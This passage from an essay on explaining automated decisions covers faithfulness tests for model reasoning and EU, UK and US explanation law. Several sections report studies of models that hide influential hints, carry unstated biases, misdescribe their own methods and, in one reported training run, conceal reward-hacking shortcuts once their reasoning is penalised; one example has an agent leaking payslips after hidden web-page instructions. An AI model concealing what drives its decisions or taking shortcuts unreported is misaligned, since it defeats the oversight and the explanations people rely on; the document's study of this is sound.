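Researchers can also study the numbers inside a model while it works. They look for a pattern of activity that accompanies a concept, such as an applicant's ethnicity, then suppress the pattern and see whether the decision changes. Finding the pattern shows only that the model has the information. If suppressing the pattern turns refusals into approvals, and the researchers did not disturb anything else, the model was probably using that information.

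This is most useful to a developer or certifier who suspects a particular fault, especially one that never appears in the written reasoning. It requires expert time and access to the model's parameters, which customers of a commercial model rarely have. It can also miss information that the model represents in some other way. A lender could hardly use it to explain each refusal to the applicant, but could ask the developer for the results of such a study before buying the model.

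### What an agent did and what it saw

An agent may take hundreds of steps, and harm may come from a combination of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, the tools it used, the results and its reasoning, including plans it rejected. Deployers should make tampering with the log detectable.

Suppose a lender's agent, while checking where an applicant works, emails her payslips to a stranger. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) would look for causes in the system's design, the circumstances and how the agent handled the task. Perhaps the lender did not filter what the agent read, a web page contained hidden instructions, and the agent mistook them for the lender's. The lender could then add a filter, block the page or ask the developer to retrain the model.

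To find out, investigators need the text of the page as the agent saw it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that manipulated material may exist only briefly. If the log contains only the page's address, investigators may find a harmless page there a week later.

Even a complete log does not put anything right. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. In 37 of them they found a clear account of how the system records or monitors actions. Only two were equally clear about recovering from a mistaken action, and only one about how people could challenge it. (Companies may have controls that they do not describe in public.)

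The applicant whose payslips leaked is not the agent's user and will normally never see its log. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each audience its own view of the same record, with an identifier for each action linking the views. Engineers would see every step. The applicant would see what the agent did with her payslips, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction.

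### Matching methods to recipients

The table suggests what to give each recipient, for a scoring model like the lender's and for an agent built on a language model.

| Recipient | Scoring model | Language model agent | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision subject | Several counterfactuals and the data about her | The facts that mattered, and the part of the log that concerns her | Whether the rule is a good one |
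| Operator or reviewer | The formula, or attributions with a published reference | Written reasoning, and a warning before any action that is hard to undo | Facts about the case that the system never received |
| Safety certifier | The formula, or attributions across many cases | Logs from tests, and studies of the model's internal computations | Conditions that nobody thought to test |
| Accident investigator | The stored inputs and the exact version of the model, to rerun the decision with changes | The full log, including everything the agent read and its written reasoning | Whether the same fault exists in other systems |
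| Court | The model itself, and an independent expert who can vary the inputs | The log, and documents showing who authorised the agent to do what | What the people who chose the system intended |
| Public | The formula or a plain account of the rules, with results for different groups | The limits on what the agent may do, and reports of serious incidents | The reasons for any one person's result |

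## Testing whether an explanation is true and whether it helps

The graduate in the Earnest example received a clear reason for her refusal, which she could try to act on. It was not the lender's real reason, but she could not have known that from the letter. A deployer therefore has to check its explanations against what its system does. It also has to test them on people, because a true explanation achieves little if the reviewer who reads it still approves wrong answers.

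### Changing the alleged reason

Researchers call an explanation faithful to the extent that the reasons it gives are the operative ones. The basic test, which Vaassen applies to operative reasons, is to change only the alleged reason and see whether the decision changes.

Suppose a language model refuses a loan and gives the applicant's four late payments as the reason. A tester removes the late payments from her file and submits it again. Because a language model can give different answers to the same question, the tester submits each version 100 times. The model approves the original file 5 times and the altered one 85 times, so the late payments mattered. (All the figures are invented.)

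The tester then puts the late payments back and changes only the applicant's college, and the model approves her 60 times. The stated reason was true, but the letter left out another that mattered nearly as much, and someone who tested only what the letter mentioned would have missed it.

A reason can also fail the test even though it contributed to the decision. If the late payments and the debts were each enough for a refusal, removing only one would not change the outcome, so the tester has to remove them together as well as separately. The altered file should also describe someone who could exist. A tester would learn little about how the model treats real people by changing a 60-year-old applicant's age to 20 but leaving in her 35 years of employment.

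*Position* (2026) describes a stricter version of this test for language models. The tester changes the facts presented as decisive in the model's written reasoning, then checks whether the new answer follows from that reasoning. For example, if a model writes that it would accept anyone with fewer than three late payments, it should accept the same applicant when the tester changes the number of late payments to two.

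*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for faithfulness. Each step of the reasoning must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the reasoning must include every critical cause, and it must meet the relevant standards, such as logic or law. The last condition is debatable, because a model that reasons badly could still report its bad reasoning accurately, and an applicant contesting a refusal would find that report particularly useful.

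### When the explainer has something to lose

The tester in this example wants to know the truth, just as an engineer debugging her own model wants the most informative explanation she can get. But a lender defending a refusal may not want anyone to find out the truth. If it expects the customer to use the explanation in a discrimination complaint, it wants one that is hard to contest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this difference in motive had received too little attention.

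The bank would not have to lie, because it can choose among several methods of producing a post-hoc explanation, and each method involves further choices, such as which reference applicant to use. Bordt and colleagues argue that in realistic cases these choices are so wide that a deployer can pick the explanation that suits it without anyone being able to tell.

An outside examiner might not help much. According to Bordt and colleagues, she can at best check that the explanation is consistent with the decision. If she has enough access to do more, she would usually learn more by testing the decisions directly. For example, someone who can send a bank thousands of applications that differ only in gender does not need the bank to explain any single decision. Bordt and colleagues conclude that if society is unwilling to leave a deployer any discretion, it has to forbid black boxes and require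 interpretable or otherwise constrained models.

This is convincing for discrimination, which shows up across many decisions, but less so for an applicant who wants to know what to change. If the bank tells her that $4,000 less debt would have been enough, she can pay off that amount and hold the bank to its word. The bank may still have picked the least embarrassing of several true statements, so it should have to commit to its method, reference applicant and rule for selecting reasons before it sees her case.

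### What reasoning models leave out

A language model can write its own reasons, which removes some of these choices. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether such reasons are complete in reasoning models, which developers train to write at length about a problem before answering.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to one of the answers. There were six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's data. When a hint influenced a model's answer, Claude's reasoning acknowledged this 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is candid.

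Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose parameters are publicly available. Each model answered 498 questions with and without hints that pointed to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer, and in 69.7% of those its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests explanations for this difference: the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the new test defined acknowledgement more broadly.

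The figure depends heavily on what counts as an admission. A second marking method, which accepted almost any mention of the hint, put the overall figure at 82.6%. For hints that quoted a Stanford professor, it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% under the main method, which checked whether the answer depended on the hint. A model might write that a professor favours answer C and then present C as the result of its own analysis. Whether this counts as an admission must be decided before the test, because otherwise a deployer could choose the more flattering figure.

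Models were least likely to acknowledge being told that they had chosen the same answer before (35.5%) and most likely to acknowledge being given an answer described as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4%). This is a problem for a lender, because the pressures in an ordinary office are more like the professor's opinion than the unauthorised access. A senior colleague's note in the file saying that the application looks weak might sway the model without appearing among its reasons.

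Applicants will normally see only the model's answer, not its reasoning. A rougher count, based on keywords, found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. One model mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning traces and none of its answers. The models had only been told to select an answer, so the omissions may not mean much, but they do show that a lender cannot test the reasoning and assume that the letter to the applicant is equally faithful.

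### Two applications that differ by one sentence

A hint in an exam question is an artificial influence. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden influences on decisions about loans, jobs and university places. A language model read a few of the applications and suggested facts that might matter. The researchers then produced versions of each application with and without a suggested fact, and compared the decisions of seven models.

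If a fact made no difference, decisions would change from refusal to approval about as often as from approval to refusal. The researchers counted a fact as a hidden influence if significantly more decisions changed in one direction than the other and the models cited the fact in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other, and neither explanation mentioned religion. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, but the refusal treated it as an insurmountable problem and the approval treated it as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Across 2,500 invented applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

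Most applicants would have got the same decision either way, so most of the explanations may have been reasonable. But the effect amounts to about 90 extra approvals in 2,500 applications. A lender that tested 50 applications would expect a difference of about two, and would very probably put it down to chance. Someone who read the refusals one at a time would also see nothing wrong, because a high debt ratio is a good reason to refuse a loan.

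The same method found influences that nobody had thought to look for, such as formal writing and fluency in Spanish. Not all of them are unfair. An employer might have a good reason to prefer a Spanish speaker, but then the explanation should include that preference.

### Incomplete or false

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that these tests mistake incomplete explanations for false ones. A model carries out so many calculations at once that any readable account has to omit most of them.

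Researchers gave three small models questions with hints and confirmed that at least 80% of the reasoning failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then replaced that reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many of the set-ups, and 60% in one. When an answer changed, the reasoning had helped to produce the original answer, even though it did not mention the hint.

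Asking again also helped in some cases. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts on about 90% of questions, while the other two did so on fewer than half. Further attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's data or was a set of black squares beside the answer. Some omissions, though not all, therefore seem to be a matter of selection.

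The objection is a good one for a safety team reading thousands of transcripts, since the team will eventually notice an influence that appears in the model's explanations only now and then. But an applicant gets one letter about one decision. If her college was the decisive factor, a letter that lists only true but minor reasons will lead her to fix the wrong thing, so leaving out a decisive reason has to count as a failure in her case.

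### A sum done one way and described another

Explanations can also misdescribe the method. In another study from 2025, which Barez and colleagues summarise, Anthropic's researchers traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a remembered table, which gave a rough sum for a number near 36 plus a number near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

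Changing the numbers would not have exposed this, because both methods give 95, so the researchers had to look inside the model. Tests that vary the inputs can show which facts mattered, but they are much worse at showing how the model combined them. The applicant mostly needs to know which facts mattered. The people who certify a system may also need to know the method, since two methods that agree on familiar cases can differ on unusual ones.

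The description of the sum was plausible but wrong, so plausibility is poor evidence that a model has described its method correctly. Many researchers seem to overlook this. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved written reasoning, and found that 21.7% made claims that depended on the reasoning being faithful. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 (40%) did so.

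*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and other evidence that models often keep writing long after they have reached an answer. Written reasons may therefore be least faithful for small decisions, such as routine loans, that models can increasingly make without them.

### Whether explanations help people predict the system

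In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result than the evidence so far, which might suggest that a model's explanations are worthless. They used a different measure, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make yes-or-no judgements about matters such as heart disease, income and whether an employee would leave. Five other models then predicted each model's judgement on a similar case, first without its explanation and then with it. The similar cases came mostly from real records that differed in one or two facts, which avoids the impossible applicant with 35 years of work at the age of 20. The score is

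(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were 70% accurate without the explanation and 79% with it, the score would be 30%, because the explanation added 9 of the missing 30 points. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks. A lender that uses a second model to write its letters should therefore give that model the first model's reasoning as well as the application and the result.

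But some explanations made the predictions worse. About 6% to 9% of the leading models' explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run over four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. If 7% of a lender's refusal letters were misleading in this way, 10,000 letters would mislead 700 applicants about how the lender would treat a similar case.

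Such explanations help people as well as software. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions more accurately after reading its explanations. The size of the improvement depended heavily on how the researchers constructed the follow-up questions, so a deployer should not be free to choose its own. For software judges, a short justification written after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning.

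These results are compatible with the hidden influence of religion on loans. An explanation that cites debt can improve predictions of a model's decisions in general, even if religion also has a small effect on them. Even when explanations score well on average, a deployer must still look for particular influences that they leave out.

### Penalising bad reasons

Google has reported evidence that penalising a model's written reasoning can teach it to hide what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the company's safety work on that model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the relevant part of the safety report.

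In a small training run, separate from any model Google released, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. During the run, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the work itself rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

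This was only one small run, and even at the end the model mentioned most of its shortcuts. But anyone who judged the training by reading the model's reasoning would have thought it was working. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason.

A lender could make the same mistake by penalising its model whenever the reasoning mentions an applicant's college. The model might stop using the college in its decisions or only stop mentioning it, and the lender cannot tell which from the reasoning alone. Earnest's drop-down menu allegedly had a similar effect on its staff. Demanding acceptable reasons can produce false ones unless somebody also tests the decisions.

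Training models to disclose what influenced them seems to work better. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to admit when a hint had influenced it, then rewarded it in further training for following misleading hints. Afterwards, the model exploited a hint without admitting it in 6% of its answers, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the first stage. It admitted the influence of hints 8% of the time before the first stage, 42% after it and 94% after the second.

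The researchers had planted the hints themselves, so they could reward the model when it correctly reported using one. A lender does not know everything that influences its model, so it cannot train the model to report every influence. But the lender can plant some influences, such as a colleague's note in a test file, and avoid penalising the model for mentioning them.

### Whether reviewers catch more mistakes

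A true explanation may still fail to help the employee who has to decide whether to follow the system's recommendation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made decisions using AI predictions accompanied by explanations of varying persuasiveness. The explanations did not meaningfully improve average accuracy. They made people rely more on the AI, but reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. People also took longer to decide.

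Another experiment had a better result. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of help on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

| Help that participants received | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The answer and its estimated probability | 55.0% | 35.0% |
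| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| The answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones, but people who read them still missed more than half of the AI's mistakes. If the AI were right 90% of the time and the rates in the table stayed the same, people who read its explanations would get about 85% of the answers right, which is worse than the AI alone. A deployer that relies on human review should run this calculation with its own figures and check whether reviewers catch the most damaging mistakes.

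One possible reason for the good result is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument. A reader who is told that the passage implies something can look at the passage. By contrast, nothing in the file can show that a prediction of default is true.

Evidence can let people check a decision when an argument alone does not. *Show me the evidence* (2026) studied people who used a language model to check facts, and found that access to the evidence behind its verdicts had powerful effects on their decisions. So a reviewer at a lender should see the bank statement that records the late payments, not only a claim that there were four, because she might notice that two of them belong to another customer.

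All these participants were using AI as an adviser. A refused applicant is in a different position. She knows her own circumstances better than any reviewer and has a strong motive to look for errors, so she may be less inclined to trust the explanation, but she also knows less about lending. A letter that works for reviewers may not work for applicants, so the lender has to test it on people like them.

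### Whether explanations make decisions acceptable

Explanations might also be worth giving because they make people more willing to accept a decision. Some scholars argue that limited openness would do this better than complete openness. The public would learn what justifies the decisions and who is responsible for them, but would not see the source code or every discussion among the system's designers.

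Complete openness could backfire. People who received everything would struggle to find the part they needed. Officials who had to choose a system's goals in public might play to the audience and be afraid to ask questions that sounded stupid, which is a serious handicap when the subject is technical. If the public had to be able to follow the code, the system might have to be simpler and easier to manipulate. Showing the code to a claimant who asked why he had been refused would probably make the refusal seem more absurd.

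This is a reasonable account of what most people want to know, but it rests largely on research into openness in government rather than on experiments with AI decisions. It is also about perceived legitimacy, and people can accept a justification whether or not it gives the actual reason for the decision. Abiri's substitutes for explanation carry the same risk.

*The Case Against Explainability*, by the law scholar Hofit Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, concludes that this is mostly what explanations to the public would do. It finds that giving reasons has four functions in law: to improve decisions, to give people a fair procedure, to respect the people on both sides as agents, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. It argues that explanations of AI decisions serve only the last function.

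Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that the law requires reasons largely to restrain the person who decides. An official who has to write down her reasons thinks more slowly and carefully, and she worries about what colleagues and appeal judges will say. An explanation that software produces for a customer puts no such pressure on the software. It often isn't what lawyers would call a reason, because it lists factors without appealing to a wider rule. But it can still make the decision seem authoritative, and language models write persuasively. The researchers therefore think that a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good.

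Having to give reasons puts no pressure on the model, but it can put pressure on the people who build and buy it. A lender that has to tell applicants that the age of their car counted against them may decide to stop using that factor. A true explanation can also help people get a fair procedure by showing them what to dispute. The worry about authority is harder to answer, because the persuasion experiment also found that people relied more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. There should therefore be evidence that an explanation helps people tell good decisions from bad ones, not just that they like it.

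### The least an explanation should have to pass

Before an explanation counts as satisfying the presumption, the deployer should have to show that:

- changing the stated reasons, separately and together, changes the decision in the way that the explanation implies
- no important influence is missing, after a search that covers race, gender, religion, likely proxies for them and comments by staff
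- people who read the explanation can predict the system's decisions in similar cases better than people who know only the result
- people who read it find more of the mistakes that testers have planted, and do not accept more wrong decisions
- an independent tester obtained these results, using methods fixed in advance and the wording that recipients will see
- the results still hold after any substantial change to the model or its instructions

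The size of a test should depend on what it is meant to detect. If a tester checks 300 randomly chosen explanations and finds none that are false, the deployer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the explanations are false. Testing for an influence as small as that of religion on Claude Sonnet 4's decisions takes thousands of applications, but software can generate and submit them cheaply. Tests with people cost more. A lender could give volunteers invented files and refusal letters, some based on a wrong entry in the file, and count how many of the errors the volunteers find with and without the explanation.

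No method is likely to produce true explanations every time. The deployer should publish how often its explanations fail, and anyone who shows that their explanation was false should get a new decision from a person. If explanations fail too often for the stakes, the deployer has not satisfied the presumption and must either find a system it can explain or apply for an exception.

A lender that uses a simple scorecard would find most of this easy. It can give the applicant the formula, which includes every factor and predicts every decision, so the tester only has to confirm that the lender uses it. The lender would still have to check that the scorecard's factors are not proxies for race or religion, and to test the letter on people, since an applicant may be unable to use even a true formula.

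## What the law now requires

No general rule in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States requires AI systems to explain their decisions. Each has narrower duties, spread across data protection, credit, administrative and AI law. Some amount to a strong presumption in favour of explainability, while others require little more than a notice that software is in use.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

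Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as an automatic refusal of credit does. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. A deployer that relies on a contract or consent must still let her express her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

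Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR also require an organisation to tell a person that it makes such decisions and to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from her directly, Article 14 when it gets the data from somewhere else, and Article 15 when she asks what it holds about her. Articles 13 and 14 usually apply before any decision, so the organisation can only describe the system. A request under Article 15 can come after a decision, and for years lawyers disagreed about whether the answer had to explain that decision. Only the GDPR's preamble, which is not binding, mentions an explanation of the decision reached.

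These rules apply whether or not the software counts as AI. *EU AI Act and GDPR* (Cooper, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) describes automated processing as anything from simple rules to adaptive machine learning. Income averaging of the kind Robodebt used would therefore count as automated processing.

An early dispute concerned who had made the decision. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave it her credit score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but withheld the details as trade secrets, and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA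 could have said it had made no decision and the bank could have said it didn't know how the score was calculated. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a deployer must comply even if nobody complains.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU settled much of the argument about explanations in a case decided in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. But her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least had not adequately explained why it couldn't. The Vienna court that had to enforce this finding asked the CJEU what the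 agency must do in practice.

The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used and how. A general description of credit scoring would not meet this standard, nor would a plausible reason chosen afterwards. The duty is to give operative reasons, as it is in US credit law.

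In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU suggested that the agency could tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. Even a lender with a simple scorecard would therefore have to add a few sentences about what the formula did with the applicant's data. The algorithm could still help a court or an expert check those sentences. The Vienna court was also concerned with checking, and the judgment's heading lists verifying the accuracy of the information among its subjects.

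Austrian law generally excluded access if it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal protected information must give that information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court, not the company, then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see.

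The ruling addresses secrecy much more than inscrutability. A company must explain how it used the data to obtain "a specific result, such as a credit profile", as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A company that cannot work this out cannot comply, and the court mentioned no exception for models that nobody understands. This seems to bar companies from using such models for these decisions, although the court did not say so. The court also left open how closely a post-hoc explanation must match the model. Violating these rights can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

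### Whether Article 22 has changed

The EU is considering changes to Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* tracks as COM(2025) 837. The Commission wanted to turn Article 22 from a right into a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. It also wanted to let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, a lender that relies on this exception may be asked why its staff couldn't have made the decision.

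The governments of the member states, meeting in the Council of the EU, dropped the change in their first draft. EDRi reported this with relief in *The Digital Omnibus*. Their May 2026 draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored part of the change. It keeps the wording of a right, along with human intervention and the chance to contest a decision, but accepts the Commission's point about contracts.

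The May draft also covers requests for access, which matter just as much to someone who wants an explanation. The Commission had proposed letting companies refuse or charge for requests made for purposes other than data protection. A borrower who was denied a loan and wanted evidence of discrimination might have been refused or charged under that rule. Under the May draft, the company would have to show that she had an abusive intention.

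On 21 October 2026, the Council agreed its negotiating position, which may differ from the May draft. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* explains that negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has a position too. The Parliament had not adopted one by 24 November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Until the two agree on a text, deployers must follow Article 22 as it stands.

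### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes assessing creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits and selecting job applicants. Article 13 requires the companies that supply such systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and to provide instructions covering accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can understand its limits, avoid relying too heavily on its output, and override or stop it. These articles help a lender's staff understand and control a credit-scoring system, but they give loan applicants no rights.

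Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that run critical infrastructure are excluded. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated.

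An amendment published in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027 and lists the rules on classification among those postponed. Article 86 is in a different chapter and formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, with most of the Act.

Article 86 probably has no practical effect yet. A system on the Annex III list becomes high-risk through Article 6, which also exempts some listed systems, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. Since Article 6 does not apply to these systems until December 2027, none of them has the high-risk status that Article 86 requires. A claimant could argue that Article 86 already applies because it refers directly to Annex III, which the amendment did not postpone. But the annex refers back to Article 6, and without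 that article nobody can tell which listed systems are exempt. A refused borrower would do better to rely on the GDPR for now.

Even after that date, the Act will largely not apply to systems already on the market until their makers significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest.

### Reasons from public authorities

Public authorities had to give reasons for their decisions long before they used computers. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own administration to do so, and most European countries impose similar duties on their authorities. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a welfare agency must give recipients its reasons and a hearing before it stops their benefits.

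A US court applied the same constitutional principle to software in 2017. Houston's school district had used a private company's secret formula to score teachers, and could dismiss those who scored badly. The teachers could not check their scores, so the judge allowed their claim to go to trial. He did not think they were entitled to the company's trade secrets, but he held that if the formula had to stay secret, the proper remedy was to stop the district from using it for such decisions. The district later settled.

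Some administrative law allows authorities to give fewer reasons when they automate decisions. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act generally requires authorities to explain their written decisions, but lets them omit the explanation if they use automatic equipment and the circumstances of the case do not call for one. This is understandable for a routine parking notice. If the exception applied to a machine learning system that stops benefits, people would lose the explanation when they most need it. Much therefore depends on how courts interpret the condition about the circumstances of the case.

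France is much stricter. In 2018 its Constitutional Council approved a law that lets authorities make some individual decisions by algorithm alone, provided the authority can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm worked in her case. The Council ruled out relying solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval, or on one whose principles the authority cannot disclose without revealing a protected secret. A neural network that stays fixed after training does not revise its own rules, but an authority that could not explain the network's results would still be breaking the law.

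In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague found that the Dutch legislation behind SyRI, a government fraud-detection program, violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. SyRI combined data from many agencies to flag people who might be committing welfare, tax or employment fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model or the indicators, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour to them, and it did not tell people that the program had flagged them.

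The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, and it did not forbid risk models. It objected that neither the people affected nor the judges could check how this one worked. They could not rule out, for instance, that a program used only in poorer districts was discriminating against their residents. The judges did not decide whether a flag counted as an automated decision under Article 22, because the law lacked sufficient safeguards for the system as a whole either way. The ruling is therefore closer to Lazar's publicity requirement than to an individual right to explanation.

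### Looser rules in Britain

On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's copy of the GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D. Companies may now make most significant decisions automatically without needing one of the three exceptions, but they must tell people about the decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention. The old restrictions mostly still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

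A British borrower who is refused a loan can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved in the decision. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling came after the UK had left the EU, so British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it.

### Refused credit in the United States

US credit law sets the same requirements whether a person or a program makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. If a credit report contributed even partly to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied the report, and she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it.

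The duty to give reasons has no exception for trade secrets or complicated models, so a lender whose model cannot produce specific and accurate reasons cannot lawfully use it to refuse people. But the reasons can be very short. The official commentary suggests that more than four are unlikely to help, and the lender does not have to reveal the formula. Most lenders can therefore meet the requirement with a complex model and a post-hoc method that picks out a few factors. The rule's effect depends on whether anyone tests those factors against the model.

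American employers have no comparable national duty. An employer that rejects an applicant after a personality test, as happened to Kyle Behm, generally does not have to explain why.

### California and Colorado

Two states have written broader rules, but companies do not have to comply with either until 1 January 2027. California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Businesses must give notice before they use it and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. If a person asks, the business must explain the logic well enough for her to understand how the technology processed her data to produce its output.

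California lets businesses leave trade secrets out of the explanation. Unlike the CJEU, the regulations do not require businesses to show the secret to a judge or regulator first, so in practice businesses make the first decision about what to withhold. The underlying privacy law does not apply to government agencies, and it exempts much of the data that banks hold about their customers because federal financial privacy law already covers that data.

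Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law, Senate Bill 26-189, drops the old law's general duty to prevent discrimination by algorithms and focuses on informing people. When software materially influences a decision against someone in an area such as credit or employment, the deployer must tell them in plain language what the decision was and what role the software played. They can also correct mistaken data and ask for a person to review the decision. A description of the software's role could be much less informative than the reasons for the decision.

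### Where each rule falls on the scale

The table matches each rule to the nearest of the four grades of strength. The matches are approximate, partly because none of these rules requires a deployer to compare its system with an explainable alternative, which a full strong presumption would require.

| Rule | Nearest grade | Main grounds for withholding an explanation | Status on 5 December 2026 |
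|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Disclosure by default | Exceptions in the GDPR and national law | In force |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Strong presumption | Secrets or other people's data, if a court or authority agrees | In force, with changes under discussion |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Strong presumption | Exceptions in EU or national law | Probably no effect until 2 December 2027 |
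| French law on fully automated administrative decisions | Outright ban on systems the authority cannot explain | None | In force |
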